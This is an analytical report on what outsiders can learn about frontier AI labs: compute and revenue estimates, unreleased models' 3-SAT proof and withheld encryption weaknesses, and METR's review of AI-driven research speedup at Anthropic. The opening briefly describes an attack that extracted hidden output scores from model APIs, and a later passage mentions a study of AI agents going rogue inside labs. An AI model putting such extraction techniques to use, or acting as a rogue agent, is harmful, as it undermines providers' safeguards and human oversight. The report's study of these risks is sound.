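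OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, and OpenAI's customers could no longer combine the two features to read off hidden scores. Later work has found further patterns but has not restored this kind of access. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the same three researchers showed that a model's scores also lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, which can help identify the model that produced them. They could extract the ellipse from small models but found this infeasible for models of the size companies sell.

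### Checking the estimates

Later disclosures suggest that outsiders are most accurate about a company's finances, less accurate about its total computing power, and least accurate about the compute used for a particular model.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which it made public in October 2026, allows some of these checks. Epoch AI had put the company's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, based on reporting by The Information that drew on Anthropic's own projections near the end of the year. According to Sacra, an investment research site, the filing gives $4.585 billion, so the estimate was 2% too low. The small error shows that the leak was accurate, but it doesn't show that outsiders could have worked out the revenue themselves.

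The filing also provides an indirect check on the number of chips. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. If the company had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s throughout the first quarter, as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, it paid about $1.28 per H100-equivalent per hour.

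That is low compared with the $1.50 to $2.50 Epoch AI had assumed for 2024. At $1.50, the filing would imply about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, and the estimate would be 17% too high. At $2.00, it would imply about 760,000, which is below Epoch AI's range. The estimate could still be right, because rental prices may have fallen since 2024 and Anthropic uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's. But it is more likely to be too high than too low, especially since Anthropic was probably adding chips during the quarter.

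Spending estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 the company's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Its mix of spending may also have changed. In Epoch AI's figures, 40% of the 2025 spending went to inference, or running models for users, whereas Downing reports that less than a third went to serving customers in the first half of 2026.

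A leak of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 is the closest thing to a check on the $16.3 billion figure that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's cloud computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The Microsoft share looks similar to Epoch AI's figure. But some of it may have been for other things, and OpenAI also rented computing from other companies, so the difference between the two amounts is not a reliable measure of the error in Epoch AI's figure.

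There is less evidence about individual models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, training took between 1.4 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate from benchmark scores was 3.6 × 10²⁵, so it was either about right or up to 2.6 times too high. Such an estimate would tend to be too high if Anthropic trained more efficiently than the developers of the comparison models.

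An error of this size matters a great deal to someone comparing two models released in the same month, though it may not matter to someone estimating whether training compute grows by 2 or 5 times a year over a long period. The error can also be worse, as with GPT-4.5, where the estimate from benchmarks is 1.4 to 11 times lower than the estimate from hardware.

### Experiments and training data

Even a perfect estimate of a model's training compute would leave out most of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of this on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI based the total on documents OpenAI had shown to investors that September, which included projections for the rest of the year. Part of the total depended on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading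 certain research costs over two years.

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their spending, which let outsiders check whether OpenAI was unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models.

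| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The general pattern held even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's share may be larger because it learned from the leading labs and needed fewer experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Nearly half of MiniMax's figure also depends on a very uncertain estimate for its video models.

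These filings show how much the companies spent on everything except final training runs, which covers small-scale experiments, basic research, text generated for training, and models they never released. They don't show what that spending produced. A competitor would especially like to know which experiments failed, so that it could avoid repeating them, but it can't learn this from a company's accounts or its released model.

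Training data is similarly hard to reconstruct. In principle, an outsider can estimate the number of training tokens by dividing a model's training compute by six times its active parameter count. But if the compute estimate is three times too high and the parameter estimate three times too low, the answer will be nine times too high. The calculation also can't show where the text came from, how the lab filtered it, or how much of it another model wrote.

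When a larger model wrote some of a small model's training text, it is unclear even what outsiders should be estimating. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Outsiders with the same information could reasonably give very different figures, depending on how they answer.

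## Mathematical and cryptographic results from unreleased models

Outsiders can fully check an unreleased model's mathematical results if the company publishes them, though they can only estimate the model's size. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs, found by internal models, that a well-known hypothesis in computer science was false. That autumn the two companies also told the US government about weaknesses their researchers had found in widely used encryption, and kept the details from the public.

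### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions with three entries each, such as "A or B or not C" and "not A or C or D". The question is whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. In this example, making A and C true satisfies both. The obvious general method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 variables and a billion billion for 60.

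Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can escape this kind of growth. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow states the proposal exactly as the claim that, for some number *c* greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time. Trying every combination corresponds to a *c* of 1. A cleverer algorithm could lower the exponent, but only to a limit. Nobody had proved this, but researchers had used it to show that many other problems must also be hard if it was true.

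The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is a fraction of *n* that keeps shrinking as the puzzle grows. Leaving out a constant, the fraction is log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n*. The table uses base-2 logarithms.

| Variables (*n*) | log *n* | log log *n* | √log *n* | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 | 10 | 32 | 0.31 |

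The fraction eventually falls below any proposed *c*, however small, so the hypothesis is false. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's constants that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a puzzle with even 2²⁵⁶ variables. The result matters for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard used the hypothesis as their main assumption. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard.

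### Two discoveries in October

OpenAI announced its proof on October 26, and Anthropic posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) within a day. Anthropic states in a note on the paper's origin that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

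Anthropic had the answer for ten days before the public did. On October 21, Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Claude was maybe not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. He presumably meant the version available to customers, and he had no way of knowing that an internal version had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis five days earlier.

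Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. The timing partly supports this, because Anthropic's paper came with a formal proof that a computer could check, and preparing both within a day of OpenAI's announcement would have been difficult, though perhaps not impossible with a model that good at mathematics. Anthropic's date of October 16 would settle the question, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it. OpenAI's manuscript is dated October 25, which does not show when its model found the proof.

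Both algorithms also count the solutions to a puzzle, which is harder than finding out whether one exists, and neither relies on random choices. These similarities could come from a leak or from drawing on the same published research. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including many standard papers on the difficulty of such problems, and OpenAI's model could have learned from the same literature.

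Anthropic had certainly received one hint that a model could settle famous questions in theoretical computer science. On the night of October 6, ten days before Claude's discovery, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts produced by an internal model. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the manuscripts solved 372 major open problems, and that if the proofs held up, the field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Anthropic's staff may have been planning to try 3-SAT anyway, but OpenAI's release may have influenced the decision to look for a proof, even if Claude found it without help.

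### What outsiders needed

By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that built on the published argument, so neither was a rediscovery. Experts had known of the question for 27 years without answering it, but improved on the published answer in about two days. Nobody can tell how long they would have taken to find a proof if OpenAI had announced only that the hypothesis was false, as it had announced o1 without its training method.

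Readers could check the mathematics without trusting either company, because OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote formal versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. The day after the announcement, Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to make sure the formal statement means what the paper's title claims. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean statement was correct and that its algorithm, though slightly slower than the paper's, was still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, agreed to study the proof with OpenAI.

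Understanding a proof can take longer than checking it. Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours verifying each step of a difficult manuscript, but could not explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the 3-SAT result.

A valid proof is also no evidence about the model that produced it. Anyone can check that the algorithm works, but they would need Anthropic's records to confirm that Claude found it on October 16 without human input. Readers cannot learn from the proofs how the companies trained the models or how often the models had failed. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given before the October 6 release.

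### The findings that the companies withheld

The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported at the time that the release had already worried some leading cryptographers. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, based on several sources he considered reliable, he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to breaking codes. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and others spread the story, and how it turned into a rumour that AI had found a much faster way to factor large numbers, which would have broken RSA.

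The rumours were hard to interpret because Anthropic had two different sets of results. It had shared one set with researchers, who discussed it at a closed meeting at MIT in November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A cryptic post by an Anthropic researcher, Steve Weis, added to the alarm. On November 30 Anthropic published the set it had shared, an attack on certain kinds of lattice-based cryptography, which is a leading approach to post-quantum encryption (designed to withstand quantum computers). The attack would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the rumours were about these papers and that there was nothing more to learn.

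Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

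### Narrowing down the weakness

The joint statement said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out an ordinary programming error in one company's product. It also said the post-quantum standards were not affected, but did not specify which of the older methods were.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred more from the NSA's announcement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger, 384-bit curve might be safe for now. He also concluded that the attack would run on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the announcement mentioned no such progress.

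Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was less specific. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This could mean that both were affected, or that he was giving cautious advice that would not reveal which one was.

On December 7 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays that the weakness affects a weaker version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer. Valsorda therefore appears to have been right about the type of cryptography and computer, and the factoring rumour appears to have been wrong. Neither company has publicly confirmed the report, and Valsorda's more precise claim about 256-bit curves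 is also unconfirmed.

Most of what the public knows came from people who had been told about the findings. Aaronson and the New York Times had sources, and the government had the companies' disclosures. Valsorda worked something out himself, but he needed an official announcement to start from. Outsiders have narrowed down the target but have not publicly established how the attack works or how much it would cost.

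The same report complicates the claim that the companies made their discoveries separately. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI's researchers already knew that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic curves, they had a valuable hint even if they found the method themselves. The companies could clear this up by publishing dates, but they have decided to withhold them.

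### Taking the findings on trust

A sceptic can check the 3-SAT result by running its Lean proof, but the public has to decide whom to believe about the encryption weaknesses. It was in the same position in 1978, when a Senate committee vouched for the Data Encryption Standard without explaining the secret behind its design.

There are good reasons to believe that the weaknesses exist. The NSA has the expertise to assess them, and British cybersecurity officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for publicity. These confirmations are not fully independent, because the officials and companies may all be relying on the same disclosures from the labs.

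It is much less clear how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA described "a significant threat" in its announcement, but on the same day three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, because the NSA was counting the discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit widely today could still expose messages that must stay secret for decades. But outsiders can't test that explanation without knowing what resources an attack would require.

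The joint statement does not include a hash of any secret document, but the companies could at least publish hashes in future to make their dates checkable. If a company publishes the hash of a secret document now and the document itself years later, anyone can confirm that the document existed when the hash appeared. GCHQ could have avoided some of the doubts about its claim to have invented public-key cryptography first if it had published a record like that.

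### Whether the findings can be contained

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against trying to keep such discoveries secret by doing less research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use. But she says nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making them. She also argues that trust in a cipher should be based on its having withstood serious attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a commercial interest that Fortune disclosed alongside her article.

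Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement. A day later, Axios reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, adds that Reuters confirmed a pause at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that Anthropic's had already lasted two months. The joint statement defended testing models for such abilities and did not mention a pause, so its readers would not have guessed there was one.

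The 3-SAT case partly supports Goldwasser. Two companies found the same result at most weeks apart, so neither could have kept it secret for long. But both had unreleased models far ahead of any public model, and nobody without such a model had found the result since 1999. A withheld discovery may therefore be fairly likely to stay secret until other groups have similarly capable models, and much less likely after that.

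Estimates of how long this will take are guesses. Mowshowitz quotes Nic Carter's prediction that open-weight models in China will make the same discoveries six to nine months after the American labs, but thinks twelve months is more likely. It could happen sooner now that newspapers have reported which kind of cryptography to examine. Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide whether to continue the pause, but warns that while it lasts, the labs won't learn what else their models could break, and someone else may find out first.

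## How fast research moves inside Anthropic: outside estimates and inside data

The October proofs showed how capable the labs' unreleased models had become, but not how quickly the labs were building better ones. By 2026 their speed depended partly on AI, because models were writing code and running experiments for the researchers who trained their successors. Outsiders disagreed about how much this help had sped up progress. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and reported its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

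The estimates measure different kinds of speed. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without getting eight times as much research done, because research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results. Even researchers who do everything twice as fast may not double the rate at which models improve, because they also need chips to test their ideas and train the final model.

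### Signs in public data

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes about half the time, with length measured by how long METR estimates the task would take a human expert. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast what the figure would be in December. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and she guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

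A faster trend also doesn't show that AI is causing the speedup. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable fraction of the labs' compute. A company can multiply its spending on a method only while that method takes up a small part of its budget.

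Other outsiders looked at revenue. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so their combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company accelerated. For example, if OpenAI starts at $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about fourfold in the first year and fivefold in the second.

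Anthropic's Mythos Preview model then scored far above the trend on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested the model might simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It also said Anthropic may have tuned its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score.

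### Eight times as much code

Anthropic published more direct evidence in mid-2026 in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

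Anthropic also asked each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. This test doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it measures progress towards a goal that people had already chosen.

Tom's Hardware objected that all of Anthropic's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and came out days after the company filed to go public. Outsiders had another reason to distrust self-reports. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about that much. In a forum discussion started by wunan, one participant cited the experiment and dismissed an Anthropic system card (the document a lab publishes about a new model's tests) in which heavy users reported a median doubling of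 their productivity. People may also save time on tasks that were not worth much. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants typically said AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

According to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a fourfold productivity gain would mean that AI is as useful as having employees do everything, including thinking and meetings, at four times their normal speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls such a gain very unlikely. Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

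Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, got a higher figure from Anthropic's own code statistic (Kwa 2026). The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest standard economic model, output then grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the result falls to 2.1 times. Others at METR disagreed, and one thought much of the extra code might have very little value.

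Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Greenblatt's model accounts for this by making software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With no extra compute, 2.8 times as much labour gives 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times the old rate of software progress.

### Eleven weeks inside

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to go public. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, working from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data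 on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they got more access than they had expected.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, where a model's work is easy to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

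In the main published measurement, METR estimated that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To put many benchmarks on one scale, METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, because going from a score of 80% to 90% is a larger advance if the remaining tasks are much harder. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

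When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation is the opposite of what outsiders had suspected after the Mythos jump.

The published scores therefore support an acceleration, but its size is very uncertain. METR's conclusion that the rate had about doubled also relied on evidence that readers could not see.

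### What the unreleased models added

METR could see the scores of models that Anthropic had never released. It dated each of these models from the day most employees could use it, to place them on the same timeline as the public ones.

These extra models helped distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. Suppose scores have been rising by 14 points a year, and after six months a new model is 7 points above that trend. The pace may have doubled to 28 points a year, or one breakthrough may have added 7 points without changing the pace. Outsiders can't tell which until they see later models. By the end of the year, the best model will be 14 points above the old trend if the pace doubled, but only 7 if it was a single jump.

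Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump, but he says the internal models rule this out. He adds that the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR said only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. Either way, outsiders who carefully followed the public models lacked the data they most needed.

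### How much was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. One researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of coding, and that with AI the staff now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled, the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called the 80% estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

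Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's contribution to labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI that helps researchers produce more ideas also gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling labour alone speeds up software progress 2.1 times, while quadrupling both labour and compute speeds it up 4 times. Based on the model's exponents, when the two grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying the same split to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's contribution to labour.

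This is partly a disagreement about what to count. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given it more ideas to test, then AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. But the gain would have been smaller without the chips, and Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating compute used in research. Anthropic's accounts show outsiders that its spending on compute has risen steeply, but not how much went to experiments each month, which they would need to know to test his argument.

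Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's result. She then assumes that labour and compute matter equally for finding better methods, so labour has to increase by the square of this speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the current increase in labour may be about 10 times.

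In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack in October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra, whose own estimate was 10, found the match surprisingly good. It is weak confirmation, though, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's assumptions could easily have produced an estimate of 4.

### What Anthropic redacted

Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could reveal that it had seen the redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it. Cotra said the redactions covered METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz said they covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers know that METR found nothing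 likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but they can't check its reasoning.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers of the Senate's 1978 review of the Data Encryption Standard similarly had to trust the committee.

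Companies had removed much less from an earlier METR study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The companies probably had less to lose, because a description of safety risks is less useful to a competitor than an account of what makes research faster.

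### Two versions of the August report

METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

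Anthropic published its next report on August 14. It said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models were scoring close to the maximum on its best tests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

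METR received a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

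The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic crosses that threshold when its progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by November, while Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's comparison doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, because METR's baseline was the average pace over a period that included a slow stretch,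 while the policy refers to the fastest earlier pace.

The public waited twelve weeks, from August 14 to November 5, to learn how the private version differed. They found out because Anthropic had shown METR the private report and allowed it to describe part of the contents, not because outsiders had reconstructed the difference themselves.

### How close outsiders came

The table compares the main estimates. Several are much further apart than the underlying views, because they measure different things.

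| Estimate | What it measures | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | Expected speedup from AI | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff poll, March | Respondents' own output | 4 times |
| METR survey, May | Value of participants' own work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Kwa, July | Research per person, from help with coding | 2.8 times in the simplest model |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October | Respondents' speed at their own work | 12 times |
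| METR, November | Improvement of Anthropic's models | About 2 times |

In Greenblatt's model, Kwa's figure implies that software progress was 1.8 times as fast as before. Models also improve through training compute, so under Cotra's assumptions, models were improving about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast overall, a figure that can be compared with METR's. By July, someone using only public information could therefore have got about a third of the way from Greenblatt's forecast to METR's estimate. But they would have had to rely on a code count that Anthropic itself said overstated the productivity gain, and their result would have been much lower if most of the extra code was useless.

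Greenblatt's forecast now looks too low, although the top of his range matches the low figure that METR said would not surprise it. METR's finding did not surprise Mowshowitz, who was puzzled that it had surprised METR's team. The labs had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research, and about six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

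People who believed Anthropic therefore did better in this case than people who discounted its claims. They relied on what the company had told them rather than reconstructing private knowledge. The sceptics had good reasons for doubt, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and workers had overestimated their gains from AI before. METR mainly helped by giving outsiders a reason to believe the claim without relying entirely on the company's word.

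### Two and a half months of foresight

In May 2026 Shlegeris asked how far into the future he would have to see, from outside, to learn as much useful for AI safety as he would by joining a frontier lab. His guess was 2.5 months, similar to the median answer from lab employees he had asked. He talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours, so most outsiders would presumably learn more by joining.

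He ranked the types of information but did not assign a number of months to each. He thought the most useful type was knowledge of safety work, such as how companies shape a model's character, which problems keep appearing in training and how staff respond to them. Employees also learn whether their colleagues make good decisions under pressure, which is hard to judge from outside even though nobody is keeping it secret. Some employees he knew had moderately changed their views on the risks because of what they learned inside, while others said it made little difference.

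He ranked early knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI had kept GPT-4 and o1 back for many months, but by 2026 companies were usually releasing models soon after testing them. Anthropic published test results for Mythos one month after deploying it internally, even though it had not released the model. Insiders can also be wrong about their own products, as OpenAI's staff were about how popular ChatGPT would become.

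Shlegeris puts algorithms and model designs last. Open-weight models reveal much of how training works, and he thinks few of the remaining details matter for safety. An employee also learns only some of one company's secrets. He estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half the knowledge gap between a well-informed outsider and the chief executive.

Twelve weeks, or 2.7 months, passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's review, which is close to his estimate. Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, so even an advantage of less than three months can include something very important.

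A lead in capability can also be converted into time. Suppose Anthropic has an internal model 5 points ahead of its best public one on the AECI. For scale, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released three months apart in 2025, differ by 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best public score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows how much time a 5-point lead represents at that rate and at the two accelerations METR estimated.

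| Pace | Points per year | Length of a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Public trend | 14 | 4.3 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 19.6 | 3.1 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 26.6 | 2.3 months |

This assumes that a point on Anthropic's scale equals a point on Epoch AI's, which may not be true because the two scales use different sets of benchmarks. The faster rates are also only illustrative, because the public trend already includes some of the acceleration and covers every developer.

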